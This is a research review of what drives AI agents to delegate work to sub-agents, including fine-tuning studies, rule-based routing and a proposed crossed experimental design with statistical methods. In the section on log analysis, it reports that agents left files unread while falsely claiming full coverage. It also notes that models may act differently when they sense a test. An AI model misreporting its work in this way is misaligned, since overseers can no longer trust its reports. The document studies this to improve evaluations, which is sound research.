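*SearchSwarm* (Lan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides a clearer before-and-after comparison. It starts with Tongyi DeepResearch, a 30-billion-parameter model made for web research, in a harness with a sub-agent tool. The system prompt "strongly recommended" that the model not handle every step itself, but the model never called the tool.

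Lan and colleagues then used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates examples instead of learning from a reward. To collect the examples, they ran a model on research questions in the same harness, recorded everything it wrote, and kept only main-agent runs that ended in a correct answer. They also removed runs with faults such as repeated identical tool calls or invented citations. In some runs, they paired a stronger main agent with weaker sub-agents, so that the main agent had to plan more carefully and check the sub-agents' reports more strictly. They then trained Tongyi to reproduce the recorded text token by token, including the calls to the sub-agent tool.

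| Model | What it received | Use of the sub-agent tool | BrowseComp score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tongyi DeepResearch | Full harness | Never | About 43.4% |
| The same model after fine-tuning | Full harness | Over 70% of the main agent's tool calls | 68.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no extra training | Sub-agent tool with only its parameters described | Less than with the full harness | 50.0% (200 questions) |
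| DeepSeek V3.2, no extra training | Full harness | Significantly more, by an unstated amount | 57.7% (200 questions) |

On two other benchmarks, GAIA and xbench, the tool made up 43% to 51% of the fine-tuned main agent's calls. These are shares of tool calls, not the share of runs that delegated. They also don't give the number of sub-agents, since one call can start several. But before fine-tuning the model never delegated, and afterward its correct answers most often involved two to five calls. The harness stayed the same, so the training must have caused the change.

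Lan and colleagues' conclusion that delegation needs explicit training, and doesn't emerge from the harness alone, holds for Tongyi but not for every model. DeepSeek V3.2 delegated more with the full harness than with the bare tool, although Lan and colleagues hadn't trained it. Tongyi had already learned to do research with a fixed set of tools, which may be why it didn't use a new one. DeepSeek's developer may have trained it on something similar to delegation.

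It's also unclear whether the fine-tuned model would delegate without encouragement, because all the reported tests with sub-agents used the prompt that recommends them. The model may have learned to delegate whenever it has the tool, or only to follow this particular prompt. Lan and colleagues are releasing the harness, training data and weights, so other researchers could find out by testing the model with a shorter prompt.

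The examples could also have taught needless delegation. Lan and colleagues checked whether each run reached the right answer, but not whether a single agent would have reached it too. A run with a correct answer would pass the filter even if it used three sub-agents to find a fact the main agent could have found in two searches. Training on many such runs could produce a model that delegates often but gains little from it.

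Part of the higher score does not come from using sub-agents. When Lan and colleagues removed the sub-agent tool, the fine-tuned model still scored 52.0% on a sample of BrowseComp questions, compared with 43.5% for Tongyi. That 8.5-point difference is about a third of the full gain. Learning to break a question into parts seems to help even when one agent works through all of them.

### A rule that counts words

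In some systems the program, not the model, decides whether to delegate. *EFFGEN* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source framework for small language models that run on a user's own machine. Before the model does anything, EffGen scores the request's complexity from 0 to 10. Below 7.0, a single agent handles the request. At 7.0 or above, EffGen has the model split the request into subtasks and gives these to several agents, which work in parallel or in sequence depending on whether one subtask needs the result of another. Above 9.0, a managing agent assigns work to specialised sub-agents.

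The score is a weighted sum of five factors. Take a 120-word request to design a payment system that contains five requirements and uses technical, business, legal and research terms:

| Factor | How EffGen scores it | Score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 8 for 100 to 200 words | 8 | 0.15 | 1.2 |
| Requirements | 2 for each, up to 10 | 10 | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| Subject areas | 2.5 for each, up to 10 | 10 | 0.20 | 2.0 |
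| Reasoning | 9 for words such as "design" | 9 | 0.20 | 1.8 |
| Tools | Number of kinds of tool the request implies | Left out here | 0.20 | 0 or more |

The total is at least 7.5, so EffGen divides the work. The tool factor could only raise the score further.

The rule depends on the wording of a request, which may be a poor guide to the task's difficulty. EffGen counts requirements by looking for questions, numbered items, semicolons and conjunctions, so using "and" five times is enough for the maximum score for requirements. The request "Rewrite this compiler in Rust" has five words and no conjunctions, so it gets 0.3 points for length and none for requirements. Matching one subject area would add 0.5. Even with the maximum for tools and reasoning, the total would be 4.6, so a single agent would have to rewrite the whole compiler.

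On benchmarks, though, wording and difficulty often go together. Requests in BeyondBench-Hard, a set of hard algorithmic problems, score 8.3 on average, while the school arithmetic problems in GSM8K score 4.7. EffGen agents would therefore probably delegate much more on BeyondBench-Hard, but because a rule triggers the delegation, the difference would be weak evidence of the model's own inclination to delegate. The same is true of AgentSpawn, another system that uses measures of complexity as its trigger.

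The developers' choice of threshold also affects the delegation rate. Srivastava and colleagues report that accuracy stays within 1% for any threshold from 6.0 to 8.0. A request that scores 7.5 gets several agents if the threshold is 6.0 but only one if it is 8.0, so two versions of EffGen could delegate at quite different rates while performing almost equally well. Removing the rule altogether lowered average accuracy by 3.6 points with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and by 7.9 points with a 32-billion-parameter one.

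A researcher can usually tell a rule like this from a model's decision by the order of events. EffGen scores a request in about 34 microseconds because it looks for words and doesn't call the model. It also logs each routing decision as a separate event. In a Codex or Claude Code transcript, the model would instead write the call to the sub-agent tool itself, often after looking at some files. The spawn counts that rose with difficulty in the program-building experiments came from calls written by the model, so they are better evidence about models.

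### Skill and frequency

Training could make a model better at directing sub-agents without making it use them more often, or the reverse. *SwarmBench* (2026) measures how well a model directs them. The main agent has to split a task, create a role for each sub-agent, choose a model for each from a pool of models with written descriptions, and combine the results. It can't answer by itself or use other tools, and the benchmark hides part of the task's context from it.

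These restrictions stop a knowledgeable main agent from solving the task on its own and making its sub-agents look more useful than they were. But they also force every main agent to delegate, so *SwarmBench* can't show whether the models that direct sub-agents best also choose to use them most often.

Other evidence suggests that how often a model creates sub-agents is only loosely connected to how much it benefits from them. In the file reviews, Claude Opus 5 gained a lot from sub-agents but never started one unless told to. With the model that Lan and colleagues fine-tuned, the number of calls to the sub-agent tool went much higher on questions it got wrong than on those it got right. They attribute this to the questions it got wrong being harder, which is plausible. A high number of calls might therefore mean that the main agent is struggling rather than that it delegates well.

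### What training can explain in closed models

The developers of closed models such as Claude, GPT and Gemini don't publish comparable accounts of how they teach delegation, but training in the broad sense must still explain a lot. If two models receive the same input and settings and one delegates far more often, the difference must come from the models themselves, whose habits come from training. The accounting runs come closest to this situation, so training is very probably the main reason delegation rates differed so much there.

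It is much harder to know which part of the training is responsible. A model could learn to delegate even when it gains nothing, either from a reward for starting sub-agents, as in K2.5's training, or from imitating examples that nobody compared with a single agent's work. Fable 5's behaviour in the accounting runs fits both explanations. A reward for finishing quickly should instead produce more delegation on tasks with many independent parts and little on small ones. Opus 5.5 fits that pattern only partly, because it also delegated work on a small library that it could complete perfectly alone.

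A developer could also discourage delegation deliberately, by penalising the total number of tokens, or accidentally, by training a model only in harnesses without a sub-agent tool. In the second case, the model might seem to avoid delegation when it is only unfamiliar with the tool, which could explain why Tongyi did not use its sub-agent tool. Low rates of delegation are therefore even harder to trace to a cause than high ones.

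Training alone can't explain differences between runs of the same model, such as GPT-5.6 Sol's runs in Codex with and without the permission sentence. But training probably affects how strongly a model reacts to such a sentence. A prompt that strongly recommended delegation had no effect on Tongyi, while DeepSeek V3.2 delegated more under the same prompt. Comparing closed models under one prompt that encourages delegation may therefore measure how readily each follows instructions about sub-agents, which could be quite different from how often each would create them without such instructions.

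## How to design an experiment that separates the causes

Claude Fable 5 delegated in 89% of runs in the accounting study by Benchek and colleagues, but in only 44% of the 100 file reviews in the study by Smyth and colleagues. Chance would hardly ever produce a gap this large, but the two experiments differed in almost every other respect.

| | Accounting | File reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 160, each requiring 7.5 files on average | 5, each with 100 to 519 files to review |
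| Harness | Ramp Harness | Claude Code 2.1.219 |
| What sub-agents can do | Read only | Depends on the role the main agent picks |
| Reasoning effort | Max | High |
| Limits | 5 million tokens and 500 steps, with the remainder shown at every step | None reported; every run ended by itself |

Fable 5 delegated less in the file reviews than in the accounting study, even though the reviews had more files to read, so something other than the number of files probably raised its rate in the accounting study. Possible causes are the higher effort setting, the unpublished system prompt and the need to search for the right files. One rate from each study isn't enough to work out how much each contributed to the 45-point difference.

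Both figures, and any average of them, depend on which tasks and harnesses researchers chose, so none of them is Fable 5's own rate. But an experiment can measure how the rate changes when researchers change one part of the setting and keep the rest the same.

Transcripts of ordinary runs can't replace such an experiment. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, advise against causal claims without an experiment or something close to one. In the file reviews, delegation appeared to make reports more honest only when the models chose whether to delegate. When Sonnet 5 and Fable 5 had that choice and left files unread, they falsely claimed full coverage in 24 of 43 runs with sub-agents (56%) and 63 of 85 without (74%). When Smyth and colleagues ordered the same two models to delegate in some runs and forbade it in others, they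 made the false claim in 52 of 79 incomplete reviews with sub-agents (66%) and 82 of 131 without (63%). Given the choice, the models had delegated more on some tasks than on others, so comparing those runs partly meant comparing different tasks.

### A crossed design

In a crossed experiment, the researcher tests every combination of the conditions. Here, the researcher would give several models the same tasks in the same harness and vary three conditions: whether the task is the easy or hard version, whether the model has a sub-agent tool, and whether it has a terminal. Good models to test are Sonnet 5 and GLM-5.3, which delegated often in the file reviews, and Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which never did.

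The harness should be open source, so the researcher can read and edit everything it sends to the model. Its system prompt shouldn't mention sub-agents, and its description of the sub-agent tool shouldn't include advice on when to use the tool. The user's message should describe only the task. Every agent should also have tools for reading and editing files, so it can finish the task without a terminal.

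| Sub-agent tool | Terminal | Ways to delegate | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Tool or command | Resembles ordinary use |
| Yes | No | Tool only | Shows whether access to a terminal changes use of the tool |
| No | Yes | Command only | Shows whether agents find their own way to delegate |
| No | No | None | Measures what one agent can do alone |

Removing the terminal takes away both the ability to launch another coding agent and the ability to search hundreds of files with a script. To separate these effects, the researcher can split the terminal condition in two and install a second coding agent, with a working account, in only one half. If agents with a terminal use the sub-agent tool less than agents without a terminal, even when no second agent is installed, scripts are probably replacing sub-agents.

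Running every model in one shared harness may distort the comparison, because developers also train models for their own tools. Kirgis and colleagues list this training among the reasons that models perform worse in open-source harnesses. A model might therefore rarely delegate in the shared harness only because the tool is unfamiliar. Smyth and colleagues instead ran each proprietary model in its own company's product because that is how people use it. As a check, the researcher can repeat the condition with both tools in each company's own product. If the models rank in the same order as in the shared harness, that harness probably hasn't distorted the comparison much.

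### Taking complexity apart

A "complex" task may have many files, a lot of text, parts that depend on each other, or problems that are hard to solve. These features usually occur together. In the five file reviews, the tasks with more files mostly had more text too. Two of the reviews, a security audit and an infrastructure review, come closest to a controlled comparison, since both had 100 files but contained about 17,000 and 54,000 tokens respectively. However, they also differed in subject and in the number of planted defects.

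To separate the features, a researcher can start from one review task and change each feature while keeping the others fixed. The original task might have 20 files, 40,000 tokens and four planted defects.

| Feature | Original version | Changed version | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of files | 20 | 200, made by cutting up the same text | Total length and defects |
| Total length | 40,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens, made by adding ordinary code to each file | Number of files and defects |
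| Independence | One file is enough to find each defect | Finding each defect requires comparing several files | Number and length of files |
| Difficulty | Obvious defects, such as a password in plain text | Subtle defects, such as a batch of payments in which the program authorises only the first account | Number and length of files |

The smallest context window among the proprietary models in the file reviews is 500,000 tokens. Even the longer version of the text fills only 40% of it, so no agent has to delegate to fit the text in.

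Each feature tests one possible reason for delegating. Total length tests whether agents delegate to keep the context short, and independence tests whether they delegate to work in parallel. The number of files may also affect parallel work, because separate files suggest a way to divide it. If difficulty alone affected delegation, that would suggest that agents look for help when they struggle.

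The researcher also has to check that the changes worked, and can use a procedure from Smyth and colleagues to do so. Before their experiment, they gave a model only the files needed to identify a defect and checked that it reported the defect. They then repaired the defect and checked that the model no longer reported it. For defects spread over several files, they also confirmed that no smaller set of those files was enough. This last check would show whether the parts of a task depend on each other. The researcher has to check difficulty separately, using the condition in which agents cannot delegate. If single agents find 90% of the obvious defects and 50% of the subtle ones, the version with subtle defects is harder in practice.

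Four features with two versions each give 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 versions of a task. With 23 different tasks and one run of each version, testing a model takes 368 runs. The researcher measures each feature's effect by comparing the 184 runs with it to the 184 without it, so every run contributes to all four comparisons. Running only the eight versions with an even number of changed features halves the number of runs, but makes some combined effects impossible to tell apart.

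### What each cause would look like

Some results of the crossed experiment are certain in advance. Agents can't call a sub-agent tool they don't have, so a drop in calls when the tool is missing is uninformative. The results in the table below are informative because they can't be predicted with certainty. To test the effect of instructions, the researcher needs one extra set of runs in which a sentence in the system prompt either discourages or encourages delegation. The Codex rule and the instruction a user reported for Opus 5 are obvious sentences to try on every model.

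| Cause | Supporting result | Result against it |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Models delegate more on the changed version of the same task | Rates are about equal on both versions |
| Tools and terminal | Removing the terminal changes use of the sub-agent tool, or agents without that tool launch others by command | Neither happens |
| Model | Models keep roughly the same order in every condition | The order changes from one condition to the next |
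| Instructions | One added sentence changes the rate | The rate stays about the same |

Causes can also interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on another. Take two imaginary models that each delegate on 20% of easy tasks. On hard tasks, one delegates 30% of the time and the other 80%. Difficulty adds 10 points for one model and 60 for the other, so the interaction is:

(80 − 20) − (30 − 20) = 50 points

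In that case, how much of the delegation is due to the task and how much to the model depends on how hard the task is. The models look identical until the tasks get hard, and then they look very different. A study that used only easy tasks or only hard ones would miss this.

Rates near 0% or 100% can also create apparent interactions. If one model's delegation rate goes from 50% to 80% and another's from 90% to 97%, the first rises by 30 points and the second by 7. But the odds of delegating grow by similar factors, from 1:1 to 4:1 (4 times) and from 9:1 to about 32:1 (3.6 times). Researchers should decide before the experiment whether to compare points or odds, so that they can't later choose the scale that gives the more interesting result.

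### Confounds and remedies

Hidden instructions are the most troublesome confound, because the benchmark, the harness and the model's provider can all add text that reaches the model. Kirgis and colleagues warn that this makes it hard to reconstruct what an agent received. A researcher can address this by saving the complete request that the harness sends for every model call, then comparing the opening requests of runs in different conditions. These should differ only where the experiment intends. Each run should also start on a clean machine, with no memory files or project instructions from earlier work. A provider could still add text on its own servers, and an outside researcher couldn't detect it.

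Fixing the harness version prevents most changes during the experiment, though a company may still be able to alter its product or model remotely. Running the tasks in random order protects against this. If a researcher ran all the easy tasks one week and all the hard ones the next, a change over the weekend would look like an effect of difficulty. In random order, the change would affect easy and hard tasks about equally.

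The tool description has to be the same for every model, but one model might happen to respond strongly to a particular word in it. Using three neutral descriptions, spread evenly over each model's runs, would show whether the results depend on the phrasing.

Reasoning effort is harder to equalise because companies' settings don't match and can change without the researcher's involvement. Lyu and colleagues used the default effort in Codex, which was "xhigh" for their early experiments and "high" for those they ran weeks later, so they compared only runs with the same version and effort. A good design would run each model at two effort levels. If a model creates sub-agents at nearly the same rate at both levels, effort probably doesn't explain much of the difference between models.

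Time and cost limits can change an agent's behaviour even when it never reaches them. Benchek and colleagues found that three models scored slightly higher with a limit of 5 million tokens than with none, and suggest that a visible budget pushes a model to settle on an answer. An agent that knows its budget might also save tokens by not delegating. The same dollar limit can allow some models far more tokens than others. At the prices in the accounting study, $5 bought about 357,000 tokens from Fable 5 and 3.2 million from Muse-Spark-1.1. The safest choice is a token limit that is hidden from the agent and well above what a run normally uses. The researcher should report how many runs reached the limit and whether sub-agents' tokens counted towards it.

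For open-weight models, the company that runs the model can also affect the results. In the file reviews, DeepSeek-V4-Flash missed 61% of planted defects when Baidu served it and 42% when Novita did. Smyth and colleagues kept each run with one provider and recorded which one, but they combined runs from both in the model's 45% delegation rate. Using one provider throughout, or reporting each provider's rate separately, would avoid this problem.

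Refusals can look like a decision not to delegate. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three of the five file reviews, so its delegation rate of zero comes from 40 runs on two tasks. Refused runs should count in a separate refusal rate, and comparisons between models should use only tasks that all of them attempt. Failed runs also need a rule. Smyth and colleagues repeated eight runs that had delivered no review. In some of these, the agent had ended by saying that work was still under way. It might have written this while its sub-agents were busy, in which case replacing these runs could have removed delegations from the count. Among failed runs, the delegation rate should exclude only those that failed for reasons outside the model's control, such as a lost connection.

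A model may behave differently when it treats a task as a test than when it treats it as a real user's request. Smyth and colleagues tried to avoid this by using neutral prompts, leaving out test-like wording and asking the model no questions afterwards, but they still list it as a limitation. Treating the task as a test might increase delegation by making the agent more thorough, or reduce it by making the agent more careful to do only what the user asked. One way to find out is to tell the agent in a random half of the runs that it is being tested. If the delegation rate hardly changes, this effect is less of a concern.

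Agents can also delegate by routes the researcher doesn't count, such as launching another agent from a terminal. A log of every program that runs on the machine would catch most of these launches. Kirgis and colleagues' advice for rare events applies here, which is to search broadly enough to miss very few and weed out false alarms by hand.

### Margins of error

A delegation rate from 100 runs is less precise than it looks. Smyth and colleagues use Wilson intervals for their error bars, and these also suit delegation rates. If a model delegates in a share *p* of *n* runs, the limits of the 95% interval are:

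[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

Sonnet 5 delegated in 61 of 100 file reviews, so its interval runs from 51% to 70%. Opus 5 delegated in 0 of 100, which gives an interval of 0% to 3.7%, and Gemini in 0 of 40, which gives 0% to 8.8%. The simpler textbook formula would give Opus 5 a margin of error of zero, even though 100 runs can't prove that it never delegates.

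Comparing two rates takes more runs than many people expect. Suppose a model really delegates in 20% of runs in one condition and 40% in another. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold, the number of independent runs per condition must be about:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.6) ÷ (0.4 − 0.2)² ≈ 78

That is roughly 80 runs for a difference of 20 points. Telling 20% from 30% would take about 290.

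Both calculations assume that the runs are independent, but runs on the same task tend to go the same way. Statisticians measure this tendency with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if the task makes no difference and 1 if every run on a task has the same result. With *m* runs on each task, the amount of independent information is:

effective number of runs = total runs ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

With 20 runs on each of five tasks and an assumed ρ of 0.3, the effective number of runs is 100 ÷ 6.7, or about 15. Sonnet 5's interval would then widen to about 37% to 81%. More runs on the same five tasks would barely help, because the effective number could never exceed 5 ÷ 0.3, or about 17.

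The assumed value of 0.3 is plausible. Grok 4.6 delegated in five of 20 runs on the proof review and in none of the 80 runs on the other tasks, which gives a correlation of about 0.2. Even at that value, the 100 runs amount to only 20 effective runs. Researchers need this correction if they want to generalise to new tasks, but the original intervals are fine for claims about those five file reviews alone.

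This mistake is common in tests of language models. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that correcting for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test. The standard error measures how far a result might be off by chance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's newer finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small, which would make the true ones about 1.7 to 2.5 times as large as published. Researchers can apply established methods such as Miller's with *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models.

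### More tasks or more runs?

Using the same tasks in both conditions recovers some of the lost precision. If one task invites delegation in both, that shared tendency cancels out when the researcher subtracts one rate from the other. Miller gives a formula for the number of tasks such a paired comparison requires:

tasks = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K) ÷ δ²

δ is the difference to detect, and *K* is the number of runs per task in each condition. ω² is the variance of the true difference across tasks, and σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances between runs on the same task in each condition. For rates of 20% and 40%, if ρ is again 0.3 and the rates for individual tasks in the two conditions have a correlation of 0.5, then ω² is about 0.061 and σ_A² + σ_B² is 0.28.

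| Runs per task in each condition | Tasks needed | Total runs in each condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67 | 67 |
| 2 | 40 | 80 |
| 5 | 23 | 115 |
| 20 | 15 | 300 |

Running each of 67 tasks once would take the fewest runs, but someone has to write each task, plant the defects and check them. Five runs on each of 23 tasks, or 115 runs, is a reasonable compromise. With four models, two levels of difficulty and the three access conditions in which delegation is possible, the experiment would take 4 × 2 × 3 × 115 = 2,760 runs. Smyth and colleagues judged 1,140 runs in their main evaluation and another 1,200 in the experiment where they ordered or forbade delegation, so this is a realistic size for a research team.

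Detecting an interaction takes about four times as many runs as detecting a simple effect of the same size. This is because an interaction is a difference between two differences, which has twice the standard error of a simple effect for the same total number of runs. The 50-point interaction in the earlier example would be easy to find with this design, but a 10-point interaction would not, so the researchers shouldn't promise to look for one that small.

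Kirgis and colleagues recommend mixed-effects regression for analysing all the conditions together, because it estimates the effect of each condition while allowing every task its own baseline. The ordinary form of this regression gives an infinite estimate of a condition's effect when a model delegates in none or all of the runs in that condition. Smyth and colleagues had this problem in their analysis of misleading reports and checked their results with Firth's method, which keeps the estimates finite. Many delegation rates have been exactly zero, so studies of delegation will probably need a similar method.

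Miller advises against reducing noise by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is, because this changes the model's behaviour and can make the differences between tasks larger. A better precaution is to compare two samples from the same model, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* does, because any difference between them must be noise. In a delegation study, this test would show whether the experiment finds "effects" between identical conditions.

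### Standards for replication

Before the first run, the researchers should fix their hypotheses, the main comparison, the rule for counting sub-agents and how they will treat refusals. A crossed experiment with four models, several conditions and two possible scales allows dozens of comparisons, and a few would look significant by chance even if none of the factors had an effect. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) also makes defining the purpose of the analysis the first step.

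Nobody can reproduce an individual run exactly, because the command-line products in the file reviews offer no way to fix the model's random choices. A replication therefore has to reproduce the distribution of results, which requires the same inputs. The archive should contain the exact model identifier, harness version, date and provider of every run, plus the system prompt and tool descriptions as the model received them. Fable 5's 89% is so hard to interpret in large part because the accounting study's system prompt is unpublished.

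Full transcripts should include those of the sub-agents, which products store in different places. They let other researchers count delegations under a different rule and study why an agent delegated. A language model can sort thousands of written sub-agent jobs into categories such as parallel reading, saving context or checking finished work. Kirgis and colleagues recommend comparing such labels with human judgements on transcripts that weren't used to write the sorting model's instructions. When Smyth and colleagues had a model judge 774 incomplete reviews eight times each, it gave the same verdict all eight times for 91% of them, but this consistency doesn't show that the verdicts were correct.

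The tasks also need checking for errors. Kirgis and colleagues examined a customer-service benchmark with 50 tasks and found errors or ambiguities in 25. Removing those 25 tasks raised the average share of tasks that agents solved in all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%. In a study of delegation, a missing file could make an agent search repeatedly and then start sub-agents, which the researcher would record as an effect of task difficulty.

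The experiment should also be repeated on new tasks, to see whether the result generalises beyond one set of files, and on later versions of the model and harness, to see how long it remains true. The model and harness should be updated separately, since changing both at once would recreate the problem with Fable 5's two rates.

Researchers should publish null results too, but failing to find a significant difference doesn't show that there is none. To claim that a terminal doesn't affect delegation, they should decide in advance what range of differences is too small to matter, then show that the whole confidence interval falls within it. For rates around 40% and a range of 10 percentage points either way, this takes about 410 independent runs per condition, five times as many as detecting a difference between 20% and 40%.

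### How much to publish

Smyth and colleagues don't publish their files, planted defects, test software or analysis code. They argue that future models could train on the material and recognise the defects, which would invalidate the test. They intend to share everything with vetted researchers who agree not to redistribute it or use it for training, and they consider their paper detailed enough for others to build similar tasks.

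The concern is reasonable for a test of whether agents find defects, but weaker for a study of delegation, which has no correct answer to memorise. Training on the tasks could still affect the result, because a model that remembered where the defects were might open three files, report the defects and never need a sub-agent. This justifies withholding the files and the list of defects. Publishing the system prompts, tool descriptions, software versions and a table of sub-agents started in each run would reveal almost nothing about either, and other researchers most need these details to interpret a delegation rate.

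Requiring approval also slows replication and gives the original team some control over who may check its work. Kirgis and colleagues still recommend combining redaction with restricted access for transcripts that raise concerns about contamination, trade secrets or privacy, and this is better than not sharing them at all.

Benchek and colleagues chose a different compromise. They published one fictional company with ten tasks and kept the other ten companies private. A public sample lets others see what the tasks are like, but it may not be typical. The published company was the easiest of the 11 that qualified, and Fable 5 scored 67.9% on its tasks, compared with 56.4% on the private ones.

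For a delegation experiment, the best compromise may be to publish a program that generates tasks instead of the tasks themselves. The original researchers could keep the tasks they used private, while anyone else could generate new ones with the same number of files, length, independence and difficulty. Every replication would then use tasks that no model had seen and could run without the original team's approval.
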